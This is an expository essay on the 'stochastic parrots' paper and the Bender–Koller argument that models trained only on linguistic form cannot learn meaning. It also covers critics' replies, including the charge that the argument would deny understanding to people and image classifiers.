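# The stochastic parrots argument about language models, and whether it would also deny understanding to people and vision models

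## What did the stochastic parrots paper say about understanding?

"Stochastic parrot" is a metaphor for a language model, the kind of computer system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The computational linguist Emily M. Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced it in 2021. *Stochastic* means random according to a probability distribution, and *to parrot* means to repeat without understanding, so the phrase describes a system that produces fluent text by choosing word forms at random, weighted by probability. It is now common shorthand for the view that language models do not understand language. Critics, among them the philosophers Simon Goldstein and B.A. Levinstein, reply that people and image-recognition systems also learn by picking up patterns, so an argument that denies understanding to language models for that reason would also deny it to people and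 image-recognition systems. Whether this reply succeeds depends on the original claim, and the passage that introduced the phrase makes several claims, only some of which are about patterns.

### How developers train a language model

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system trained to estimate how likely a token is, given the text before it or, in some designs, the text on both sides. Tokens are the pieces that software cuts text into before the model processes it. A token can be a single character or a whole word, but most current systems use words and fragments of words, so "unhelpful" might become "un" and "helpful".

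Today's chatbots are built on next-token prediction, the version of the task that uses only the preceding text. Given the unfinished sentence "She filled the kettle and put it on the", a model might assign "stove" a probability of 0.55, "hob" 0.20, "table" 0.08 and "moon" 0.0001, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (the numbers are invented). Training software then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is −ln 0.55, or about 0.6, if that token was "stove", and about 9.2 if it was "moon". The software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to reduce the penalty slightly, then moves on to the next token. Over the whole collection of text, it reduces the average of −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t.

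Pretraining is this procedure carried out on a huge amount of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is always the next token. To get a low penalty, the model has to learn more than spelling and grammar. For example, it has to give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". Pretraining therefore leaves the model with a lot that works like knowledge, and the dispute is over whether it should be called knowledge. To produce text, software draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. With the figures above, it would draw "stove" about 55% of the time.

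A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may respond to a question with another question. Companies that sell chatbots train the model further to address this. People write sample answers for it to imitate, or compare pairs of its answers and mark the one they prefer. Engineers use the comparisons to build a second model that predicts the raters' preferences, then adjust the language model to score well with it. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The feedback can also be automatic, as when a program checks whether a calculation is correct or whether code runs. The resulting model still assigns probabilities to tokens, but those probabilities no longer reflect only what was likely in the collected text. Bender and her co-authors discuss pretraining and the retraining of models for particular tasks, but not training on people's ratings.

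### A paper about size

Bender (2024) says in *What we can do with what we know about how language works* that the paper grew out of a private exchange on Twitter with Gebru, who then worked at Google. Google's internal review approved it in October 2020. In late November the company asked Gebru to retract it or remove the names of its Google authors. She objected, and by Bender's account Google fired her on 2 December. The following February, less than two weeks before the conference where the paper appeared, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The fourth author was Angelina McMillan-Major, of the University of Washington. The press covered the firings heavily, and many people first heard of the paper through them.

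In the paper, subtitled *Can Language Models Be Too Big?*, Bender and colleagues first discuss the environmental harm of large models. They cite an estimate that training one model, together with an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about five tonnes a year. The people harmed by a warming climate, they add, are seldom the people whose languages the models serve. They also argue that a large dataset isn't necessarily representative. The training data for GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, was collected by following links from Reddit, where a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. And if a dataset is too large to document, they argue, nobody can say what is in it.

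Most of the harms the authors list follow from those points. Models repeat and amplify the prejudices in their data, and extremists could use them to fill message boards with posts from imaginary sympathisers. In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". None of this depends on a theory of meaning, so a reader could reject everything the authors believe about understanding and still accept most of their recommendations, which are largely to budget for energy, document data and consult the people a system affects.

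Bender and colleagues discuss understanding as part of a complaint about wasted research effort. In 2018 Google released BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, and it and its successors soon scored very well on tests of language understanding. Bender and colleagues reply that "no actual language understanding is taking place", and they give two reasons. First, when researchers edited the test questions to remove accidental clues, they found that the systems had been relying on those clues. Second, Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had argued in a 2020 paper that a language pairs forms, such as sounds or marks on a page, with meanings, and that a language model has no access to meaning because its training data contain only forms.

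The experiments are evidence only about BERT and its relatives, and a later system might pass the edited tests. The theoretical argument, if sound, applies to a model of any size trained only on text, and no test score counts against it.

### The passage, claim by claim

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" compares language models to parrots in five sentences and a footnote on pages 616 and 617, in a main text that runs from page 610 to page 619. Just before that passage, the paper says that people who communicate share common ground and know that they share it, have something they want to get across, and keep track of what is in each other's minds. The passage then denies that anything like this lies behind a language model's text.

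The argument starts with communicative intent, meaning what a speaker wants to get across by an utterance. A person who writes "the bridge is closed" normally wants somebody to know about the bridge. According to Bender and colleagues, a language model's output has no such purpose behind it, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine cannot share thoughts anyway. In *🎯🦜*, which goes through the passage sentence by sentence, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) raises the obvious objection that the internet consists in large part of people sharing thoughts with listeners. He answers that the data preserve those people's wording but not the intent behind it, which seems the best reading of a badly compressed sentence. The footnote adds that steering a model towards a topic or a style does not give it intent either, and offers as a test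 whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of the output.

The denial of any model of the world is harder to interpret. It could mean that nothing inside the network corresponds to how things are, a claim about its internal workings that researchers can investigate. It could also mean that no such model, if there is one, connects the words in the text to the things they describe. Salvaggio takes the second view and stresses that the grammatical subject of the sentence is the text. He allows that the output may rest on a model of a closed world made up of the training data, which would be a picture of how people talk. The reason the paper gives straight afterwards, the absence of sharing thoughts with a listener, concerns intent and the reader's mind but has little to do with the world, since a system could lack conversation partners and still contain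 a good map of France. The denial therefore has to rely on the earlier argument about form and meaning.

Salvaggio finds it hardest to accept the paper's denial that a language model's text is grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because an industry now uses RLHF to calibrate models to what an imagined reader will like. One can answer that the raters and engineers do the imagining and the model is only shaped by it. But that answer needs some defense, which was unnecessary in 2020, when the authors could point to models with no such training.

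"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, using probabilistic information about how they combine but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". In an interview recorded in October 2024 (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025, *Unsafe AI for Education*), Bender was asked whether the systems don't produce novel text all the time. Bender answered that "stochastic" conveys this, since the parroting follows a probability distribution and need not be verbatim. Novel wording is therefore consistent with the definition, though readers often take "stitching together" to mean copying out scraps of old text. "Haphazardly" is still a poor description of a procedure that gives "stove" a probability of 0.55 and "moon" 0.0001. The part of the definition that matters for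 understanding is "without any reference to meaning", and it depends on what "meaning" refers to. Bender and Koller had defined meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and something outside language. If meaning is defined that way, the claim is that a language model chooses each token using only information about other tokens.

The paper's remaining claim is that readers bring to any fluent text the habits they use with human speakers, so the coherence they find in a model's output is "in the eye of the beholder". This claim depends on the others, because Bender and colleagues say that the reader's sense of having understood is an illusion *if* the other side of the exchange has no meaning to convey. The human tendency to find a mind behind words explains how people could be wrong about language models, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since the same tendency operates when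 the words do come from a mind.

### What existed in the autumn of 2020

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discusses models that were much less capable than their successors and that people used differently. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest one widely discussed at the time, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text. Google had two larger models, GShard with 600 billion parameters and Switch-C, which the paper dates to 2021, with 1.6 trillion. As an example of text that seems coherent, the paper reproduces GPT-3's answers to questions about the Wagner group, the Russian mercenary company, including a long and confident biography of its leader.

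In 2020, few people outside research had read text generated by a language model. Language models were usually parts of larger systems. Speech-recognition software, for instance, would propose several possible transcriptions of a recording, and a language model would rank them by how much they resembled ordinary text, so the information still came from the person speaking. In slides for a medical audience, Bender describes the later change as a shift from asking which string is more plausible to asking what word comes next. According to the interview that Bender and colleagues published in 2025, the authors felt they were "on thin ice" with this part of the paper, because generating text for people to read was still a marginal use. ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Asked how it felt to see her predictions come true, Bender has replied that they were warnings. She lists people's enthusiasm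 for synthetic text among the things the authors failed to foresee.

This history explains why the paper uses "stochastic parrots" in two senses. The paper's definition applies to language models as such. Two pages later, near the end, Bender and colleagues ask how society might limit the harm from language models "used as stochastic parrots" while keeping them for speech recognition. Here the phrase refers to one way of using a model, which is to generate text with no speaker behind it.

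### How the authors read it now

Bender was one of two co-authors who returned to the phrase in 2026. In a May post of "frequently unasked questions" about it, she called "stochastic parrot" a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis. She referred readers who want the argument to her 2020 paper with Koller, which includes a thought experiment about an octopus. In the 2024 interview, she had already called the phrase "just a description" when applied to a language model, but a dehumanising insult when applied to a person. In a lecture summary of the octopus paper, Bender (2025) says, among other points, that language models are trained on string prediction and that form is their only input.

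The clarification is fair to the text, since pages 616 and 617 contain only a few sentences of assertion and a reference to work published elsewhere, with no proof that machines cannot understand. But even as a description, "without any reference to meaning" can be false of a given system, and it loses its main support if the 2020 argument fails.

Bender has also explained where the phrase "stochastic parrots" came from, and she mentions a similar phrase, "randomized parrots", from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. She regrets that the noun makes people think of the bird. She says in the interview that real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives, and that the verb "to parrot" is a better guide to what the authors meant.

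Mitchell denied in the title of a March 2026 post that AI is a stochastic parrot. She was clarifying that the phrase applies to language models, not to the "AI" systems that companies build around them. A commercial chatbot in 2026 may search the web, run programs and keep notes on its user, and it would be a mistake to credit or blame the language model for all of that. Salvaggio, who draws on Mitchell's post, doubts that these additions make much difference to meaning. A chatbot that checks a live timetable can correctly report that a train has left, but the model receives that information as more text.

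The line between a language model and the system around it is not always clear. In the 2024 interview, Bender calls the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results "a stochastic parrot thing", though they come from a language model with a search engine attached. A search tool sits outside the model, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model's own parameters, so it can't be counted as part of the surrounding system. The 2021 paper defined a language model as a system trained on string prediction, and did not need to settle whether a network that has also had months of other training still fits that definition.

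### The phrase in general use

Most people who use the phrase have none of these distinctions in mind. In a January 2024 *Wall Street Journal* column, reproduced in Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, the language writer Ben Zimmer reports that the American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT". He says sceptics use it to point out that language models cannot understand language and only parrot back plausible text. El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) explains the phrase as meaning that the chatbot has learned to repeat whatever is most probable in each conversation and understands none of it. The opposing camp has used the phrase too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u", which Bender took as an attempt to belittle people in order to make machines seem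 more impressive.

In *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, the journalist Jesse Singal quotes the researcher David Manheim, who complains that people keep repeating the phrase "stochastic parrots" without specifying what the argument is. When they do specify one, it tends to be that a language model only matches patterns and therefore cannot understand.

In the popular argument, the problem is how a language model learns, so the argument would apply to anything that learns by picking up regularities of any kind. For Bender and her co-authors, the problem is that the model learned from form without meaning, and that nobody is trying to say something through its text. They did invite the confusion, since their most quoted sentence describes stitching and probability, while the premise about form is in an earlier section. A child who learns words by noticing which sounds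 go with which objects is also learning patterns, but has more than form to learn from. The popular argument would therefore apply to the child, while Bender and her co-authors' argument, at least on its face, would not.

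## What argument does the phrase rest on?

The claim that a language model works "without any reference to meaning" rests on Bender and Koller's 2020 paper on natural language understanding (NLU), *Climbing towards NLU*. The paper argues that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, no matter how much text it is given. It grew out of a long quarrel on Twitter over whether models such as BERT understand language.

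### Form, meaning and understanding

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, the bytes in a text file, or the movements of a speaker's mouth or a signer's hands. They define meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, and write it as M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. E × I contains every possible pairing of an expression with an intent, while M contains only the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. "It's cold in here" belongs to several pairs in M, since a speaker can use it to report the temperature or to get somebody to close a window. The intents concern things outside language, but these need not be physical, since people also talk about bank accounts, computer files and imaginary worlds.

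Linguists separate what a speaker wants to get across from an expression's standing meaning, which stays the same in every context. The standing meaning of "It's cold in here" is about temperature, whatever the speaker wants to get across. Bender and Koller pair expressions with their standing meanings in a second relation, C ⊆ E × S. They leave open what standing meanings are and what ties a word to its object. They require only that a standing meaning has an interpretation, for instance some way of checking it for truth against a model of the world, so C also connects expressions to something outside language.

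To understand an expression is to retrieve i given e. In her later slides, Bender adds "in a context", which the paper's account already assumes. The listener hears e, works out its standing meaning s, and then uses the situation and guesses about the speaker's mind to arrive at i. In one of the paper's examples, from the psychologist Herbert Clark, someone says that a photographer asked them to "do a Napoleon", and the listener has to work out that this means posing with a hand inside the coat.

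This is a demanding definition. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) connects the argument to the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between what an expression means and what a speaker means by it. A system could conceivably know what expressions mean but be very bad at working out what speakers mean by them. Bender and Koller deny that language models understand either kind of meaning.

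### The argument in premises

Bender and Koller don't number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language, either communicative intents (M) or standing meanings that have an interpretation (C).
2. Understanding an expression means recovering the speaker's intent from it in context, which takes knowledge of both relations.
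3. A language model learns only by predicting strings, so its training gives it nothing but forms.
4. Forms alone don't carry enough information to work out either relation.
5. A system cannot learn a relation from data that don't carry enough information to work it out.
6. A language model therefore cannot learn either relation, and does not understand language.

Premise 3 is true by definition, because Bender and Koller use "language model" for any system trained only on string prediction. This definition also limits the argument, which they say doesn't apply to a model trained further on reading-comprehension data, for example, since those data specify how pieces of text are related in meaning. Premise 5 is close to a truism, provided that the system brings no relevant knowledge of its own. Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. Bender and Koller support it partly with research on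 how children learn words, but mainly with thought experiments.

### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other over an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. It notices which words appear in similar contexts, and eventually it can predict very accurately how B will answer A. Bender and Koller grant O intelligence and ample data so that nobody can blame its later failure on a lack of either. O still has no experience of the things A and B write about. If shown a coconut and a mango, it could not tell which one was the coconut.

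O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. O can reply convincingly while A makes small talk, because such messages serve a mostly social purpose and the replies only have to be coherent. This step is meant to show that a system can keep up a conversation without understanding it.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it cannot build the device and try it. But it recognises that the message resembles earlier ones about nails and mangos, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that reply. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller argue that she supplies all the reply's meaning herself, because she assumes that anyone who writes English has something to get across. The same idea appears in the 2021 paper as the claim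 that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder".

Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. A stock reply no longer works, because a helpful answer has to connect the words with real sticks and a real bear. Bender and Koller say O would give itself away at this point, if A survived long enough to notice. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they typed in a similar plea.

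In the bear scene, B might also have no idea how to fight off the bear, and O could know what a stick is and still fail to invent a weapon. People raised such objections when Bender and Koller presented the paper, and the researcher Julian Michael collected and analysed them in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). He thinks the objections miss the purpose of the story, which is to illustrate the argument rather than to serve as a test. He quotes Bender's comment in the conference chat that the thought experiment was meant to show what is missing from O's input, whether or not O could fool A. On that reading, the story only makes it easier to see what B has and O lacks, and O's failure isn't evidence for premise 4.

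### Java, photographs and a Thai library

Bender and Koller acknowledge that the octopus has to learn a whole system of communication and reason well enough to be helpful, so they add two narrower cases.

In one of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, engineers train a language model on all the well-formed code in the programming language Java on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model sees only the code. It never sees a program run or gets examples of inputs with their outputs. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. The engineers then ask the model to execute a program. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous and unfair, and say that this is the point, since the code doesn't include information about how to execute it.

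In the other thought experiment, the model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Somebody then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. The model has had both words and images, but no sign of which words go with which images. So, on Bender and Koller's view, sensory data are not enough if the learner gets them separately from language.

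Bender (2023), in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, puts the reader in the octopus's position, trying to learn Thai in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time but nobody to talk to. Someone has removed every document that contains pictures or any writing that isn't Thai. The reader could look for sequences that recur often and guess that they are grammatical words or endings, or look for a book that is obviously a translation of one they know well. Bender answers that only strategies that bring in outside information work.

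The translation strategy needs little outside information. If a reader can recognise a familiar book without pictures or familiar letters, some of its content must show in its form, perhaps in the length of the chapters or the way names recur. That one book might then help the reader decipher much of the library. But the reader starts with a first language and a lifetime in the same world as the Thai writers, and a language model starts with neither.

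### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

The philosopher John Searle published a similar thought experiment, the Chinese room, in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. From the outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle argues that nothing inside it does.

Searle assumes perfect performance and denies that it amounts to understanding. Bender and Koller doubt that a system that learned only from form could perform perfectly. Their argument depends on how the system got its abilities, while Searle's applies to computer programs in general. He would say that following the rules in his room isn't understanding even if a fluent Chinese speaker had written them. Bender and Koller leave open that a program could learn meaning from richer data, so a reader can reject Searle's conclusion and accept theirs.

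In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a system's symbols can be about anything if the system can explain each one only with more symbols. He called this the symbol grounding problem. His illustration, as Bender and Koller retell it, is a person who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads to more words the person doesn't know.

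Bender and Koller adopt this problem and say that any human or machine has to solve it to learn a language. But their definition of understanding also requires working out what a speaker intends. A robot that reliably applied "coconut" to coconuts would have connected that symbol to the world, but it would still have to work out what A wanted when she typed the word. The octopus also has better material than the dictionary reader, because it has a long record of two people using words with each other while things happen to them.

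### Could the octopus work it out?

Bender and Koller call it "hopeless" to reconstruct intents from forms without some way to form and test hypotheses about those intents. Critics including Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a good enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages. It could also test some of them against later messages. If it guessed that the messages came from a place with a regular cycle, it could predict when the next "good morning" would arrive and check that prediction, but it could not check whether morning is bright.

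Michael develops this objection by comparing meaning to a latent variable, which can't be observed directly but can be inferred from its effects. Suppose you have a record of whether a woman carried an umbrella each day, with no mention of the weather. Using a statistical model called a hidden Markov model, you might find that there are two types of day, that each type tends to last for several days, and that she usually carries an umbrella on one type and seldom on the other. You couldn't identify the types as wet and dry from the record alone, but a few days' weather reports would be enough to label all the other days. This method requires assuming from the start that hidden states produced the record, which Michael notes is a strong assumption.

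In Michael's own example, O has worked out from the messages where every colour word lies on a scale from light to dark, on another from warm to cool, and on enough others to tell the colours apart, but it does not know what "light" or "warm" means. It then follows the cable ashore and asks A to demonstrate the ends of each scale. Now it can apply "lavender" correctly, though nobody has ever shown it anything lavender. Michael concludes that O must have learned the word's meaning partly underwater and partly on land.

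Bender conceded part of this in the conference chat. She wrote that there is a lot of information in the patterns of language, and that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle use them to get a long way. Michael concludes that a learner with only form cannot get some part of meaning, possibly a small part. This is a much weaker claim than that such a learner gets no meaning at all. He also reports a suggestion that built-in expectations could supply some of the toehold, such as an expectation that texts tend to report events in the order they happened. Premise 5 works only if the system starts with nothing relevant, and any learning system has some built-in expectations, so the premise is less secure than it looks.

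None of this gives the octopus any experience of the things the words refer to. Before it goes ashore, it knows in detail how the colour words relate to one another, but it has no way to know that they refer to colours. Depending on how "meaning" is defined, the octopus either has no meaning or has most of it with one piece missing. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls Bender and Koller's proof straightforward and convincing under some mainstream definitions of the word, but not all. Even *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), which attacks the assumption that text is too little to learn from, agrees that no language model by itself will understand instructions in the sense of carrying them out in the world.

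### What a learner can get from assertions

Shared Java code includes unit tests, short checks in which a programmer writes down what a piece of code should produce, such as `assertEquals(square(7), 49)`. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from such tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them, and they count that as partial grounding. Michael answers that the learner doesn't need to be specially equipped, because a model that has to predict what follows `assertEquals(square(7),` already has the task of squaring seven.

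Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, investigated how much a learner could learn about meaning from assertions. To make the task easier, they let the learner query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given surrounding text, and it always gets a true answer. Using a finite number of these queries, the learner has to give each expression an internal code. A second procedure, which cannot make queries, then uses two codes and the surrounding text to decide whether the expressions have the same value there. If the second procedure is always right, the learner has *emulated* the meanings in the language.

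Merrill and colleagues prove that this is possible for any language in which an expression has the same value wherever it appears. Sums of whole numbers are an example. To find a code for "2+6", the learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each has the same value as "2+6". The first match is "8", so the learner uses the position of "8" in the list as the code. "5+3" gets the same code, and "2+2" gets a different one.

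Most languages aren't like that, because they contain variables, pronouns and other expressions whose value changes with context. For these, Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation can be impossible. Their example is a family of languages made up of tiny programs like this one:

```
def leq():
    return 10 < M
print(leq())
```

`M` stands for a fixed number that the learner doesn't know. Other programs in the same language have other numbers in place of 10. `M` can also be infinite, in which case `leq()` is always true. Suppose the learner asks whether `leq()` has the same value as `True` in the programs with 10, 100 and 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. `M` could still be either infinite or 1,001. In the program with 1,001, `leq()` is true if `M` is infinite and false if it is 1,001. More questions only move the problem to larger numbers, and the learner has to stop somewhere.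 So no procedure can emulate every language in the family, even though anyone who knows `M` can run all the programs.

This gives premise 4 some support, because it is a definite case in which even perfectly reliable assertions leave meaning open. Merrill and colleagues say that they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder, since a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text. The result also depends on requiring emulation to be free of errors. If the numbers in the programs have an upper limit, as they would in practice, the learner can find what it needs to know about `M` by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. Without such a limit, a human programmer who could find out about `M` only by asking such questions would fail too.

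The positive result is limited because the learner's codes record which expressions are equal but don't connect "8" with eight of anything. Merrill and colleagues agree with Bender and Koller that if meaning consists of identifying things in the world, an ungrounded system cannot understand it.

### Would such a system fail a test?

Bender and Koller reach two conclusions that people often confuse. They argue that form alone cannot, in principle, determine meaning, and they predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". *The Dangers of Underclaiming* criticizes researchers who cite Bender and Koller as if they had measured how well particular models perform. One group cited them to motivate a change in how language models are trained, though a model trained that way still learns only from form.

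The prediction doesn't follow from the claim about principle, because passing a written test only requires producing more form, which Searle's room could do. Bender and Koller connect the two by arguing that people constantly say new things, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a system could also answer new messages without understanding them or storing replies, by learning the structure behind them, as the statistical tool did with the umbrellas.

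Bender and Koller come close to this possibility when they discuss translation software trained on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They write that if it became as accurate as software that learns from translated examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. That would preserve the claim about principle, but translation could no longer be used to test for understanding.

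It is also hard to see what could refute the prediction that some test would expose the system, since it doesn't specify which test. Michael recalls a 2015 discussion of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Somebody asked Leora Morgenstern, who helped propose the challenge, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was". Her suspicion was reasonable, since systems later scored over 90 percent on a version of the challenge while doing badly on other tests. But Michael points out that a person who responds to every success this way is no longer taking evidence into account.

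He suggests that the prediction is better understood as one about generalisation. O only observes, so it may learn which things usually occur together without learning what causes them, and then go wrong when something rare, like a bear attack, becomes common. The same could happen with Java if programmers are consistent in which results they test and the learner cannot separate those habits from how the language works. Researchers can at least use this version of the prediction to decide where to look for failures.

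Bender and Koller did make some specific claims. They had GPT-2 complete the words "Three plus five equals" five times, and it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that simple arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". That claim was proved wrong within the year. The blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the paper's prompts on GPT-3, which had also learned only by predicting text. Michael reports that it got the arithmetic right and produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. He isn't much impressed by the advice, since Branwen had to word the prompt carefully and GPT-3 had almost certainly seen similar advice in training.

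A year later, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) wrote in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that the best models still lapsed into incoherence often enough to look like stochastic parrots. They found no definitive reason why future models would have to do the same, and thought that scepticism about those models might be premature.

The paper's prediction about where fluent systems would fail has done badly. By 2025 and 2026, its examples were no longer difficult. An ordinary chatbot can add three and five, criticise the design of a coconut catapult, suggest what to do about a bear and work out what a short Java program will print.

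But these chatbots are poor test cases for a claim about form alone. Many also learned from images, people's ratings of their answers, or the results of running code, and Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover systems that get information beyond form. The chatbots' successes therefore don't strictly refute the prediction, nor do their remaining mistakes confirm it. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, the slides for a February lecture, Bender (2026) still gives the argument in the same terms as in 2020. Her example of a language model is GPT-3, which fits the argument much better than the chatbots people were using by then.

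## What is the charge that the argument overgeneralises?

Most people who call a language model a stochastic parrot leave out Bender and Koller's premise about form and say only that the model matches patterns. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that this reasoning overgeneralises because it would also deny understanding to things that plainly have it.

Their paper asks whether systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions. They conclude that language models have internal states that represent the world, but they leave open whether the models act consistently enough for anyone to credit them with goals. The parrots argument is one of three sceptical arguments they try to answer, and they treat all three as attacks on the claim that the models represent the world.

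### How Goldstein and Levinstein make the charge

Goldstein and Levinstein describe the parrots argument as the view that language models are sophisticated matchers of statistical patterns. They say its core claim is that developers train a language model only to predict the next word, so it reproduces patterns from its data without understanding what it produces. They add that its proponents often cite fluent nonsense as evidence, such as a model that agrees with contradictory premises in different conversations.

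They reply briefly that the argument "potentially overgeneralizes", because human cognition also involves a good deal of pattern recognition and statistical learning, and nobody concludes from this that people can't understand. They also mention computer vision models, which learned from patterns but which researchers often take to represent features of the world. In their view, the important question is whether training leads a system to develop more sophisticated abilities. They are less cautious in a summary a few pages earlier, where they leave out "potentially" and mention only human cognition.

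Goldstein and Levinstein cite no research on how people or vision models learn, so at this point the charge is only a sketch. The comparison is also uneven, because they credit people with understanding but vision models only with representing features of the world, which is weaker. A system could have an internal state that reliably stands for cats without understanding anything about them.

Critics of the parrots argument also say that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict the next word, that models have abilities nobody explicitly trained them for, and that researchers have found structured representations inside them.

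### Proving too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning, applied to another case, leads to a conclusion we have good reason to reject. The eleventh-century monk Gaunilo made this objection to Anselm's proof that God exists. Anselm had argued that the greatest conceivable being must exist, since otherwise one could conceive of a greater one. Gaunilo answered that the same steps would prove that a perfect island exists. His objection gives us reason to think the proof is flawed, but it doesn't identify the mistake, and philosophers still disagree about what it is.

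The popular argument about language models can be written as a schema, with S standing for any system:

1. S learned from patterns.
2. Nothing that learned only from patterns understands.
3. So S does not understand.

If S is a sighted child, she learned the word "dog" partly by noticing which animals were around when people said it. She therefore learned from patterns, so the schema implies that she doesn't understand the word.

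An image classifier also fits the schema. Engineers train it on labelled photographs, adjusting its parameters to raise the probability it gives to the correct label. They typically use the same penalty formula as in next-token prediction. The schema therefore implies that the classifier doesn't understand what is in a photograph.

This reasoning has a gap, because line 2 is about things that learned *only* from patterns and line 1 leaves out "only". Adding the word to line 1 makes the argument valid but harder to apply to the child. Goldstein and Levinstein say that human cognition involves pattern recognition, but that doesn't show that people learn from nothing else. Children also have parents who correct them, objects they can pick up and drop, and whatever expectations they were born with.

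Whether a parent's corrections count as patterns depends on how broadly we use the word. Parents correct some utterances more often than others, so a child could learn from the corrections as she does from any other regularity. If "patterns" covers every regularity in a learner's experience, the child learned from little else, apart from what evolution supplied, and the charge has a good chance of succeeding. If it covers only regularities in text, the argument no longer applies to the child or the classifier, but it is then an argument about text rather than patterns in general.

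A counterexample to line 2 must be something that understands despite having learned only from patterns. The child plainly understands, but a sceptic can deny that she learned only from patterns. A sceptic can also deny that the classifier understands anything, though it plainly did learn only from patterns. So pointing out that children, classifiers and language models all pick up regularities is not enough to support the charge.

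### Three ways to respond

Someone who holds the popular argument can accept its conclusion for every case, narrow the general premise in line 2, or give that premise up.

The conclusion is easy to accept for the image classifier, since many people would say that it sorts pictures without understanding them. It is much harder to accept for people. If nobody understands language, then a lack of understanding doesn't distinguish a language model from the person who built it. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accepts a similar consequence of a related argument about reasoning, and denies that people are general reasoners. That is a much weaker claim than denying that people understand what they say.

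The best-known slogan for the charge is Altman's tweet, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", which he posted four days after the release of ChatGPT (Weil 2023, *You Are Not a Parrot*). It is ambiguous between accepting the argument's conclusion and rejecting its premise. Under Bender and her co-authors' definition, the tweet means that none of us refers to anything when we talk. Altman more likely meant that people also produce words by some statistical process and do very well at it, so being a stochastic parrot doesn't rule out understanding.

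Bender told Weil that people are not parrots and do not just "probabilistically spit out words". This answers the charge if she can say how people differ from parrots. Her complaint that the tweet belittles people may be fair, but it doesn't answer the charge, which assumes that people understand and uses this to test the premise.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) develops the charge further in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. The journalist Kelsey Piper had argued that chatbots are more than next-token predictors because developers also train them in other ways. Her commenters objected that this training only added layers to a machine that still basically ran on prediction. Alexander replies that this confuses levels of description. He argues that at any level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a person is also a predictor, of the next piece of sensory data,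 and that at levels where the person is something more, so is the AI. His charge applies to a premise about prediction, which is narrower than a premise about patterns.

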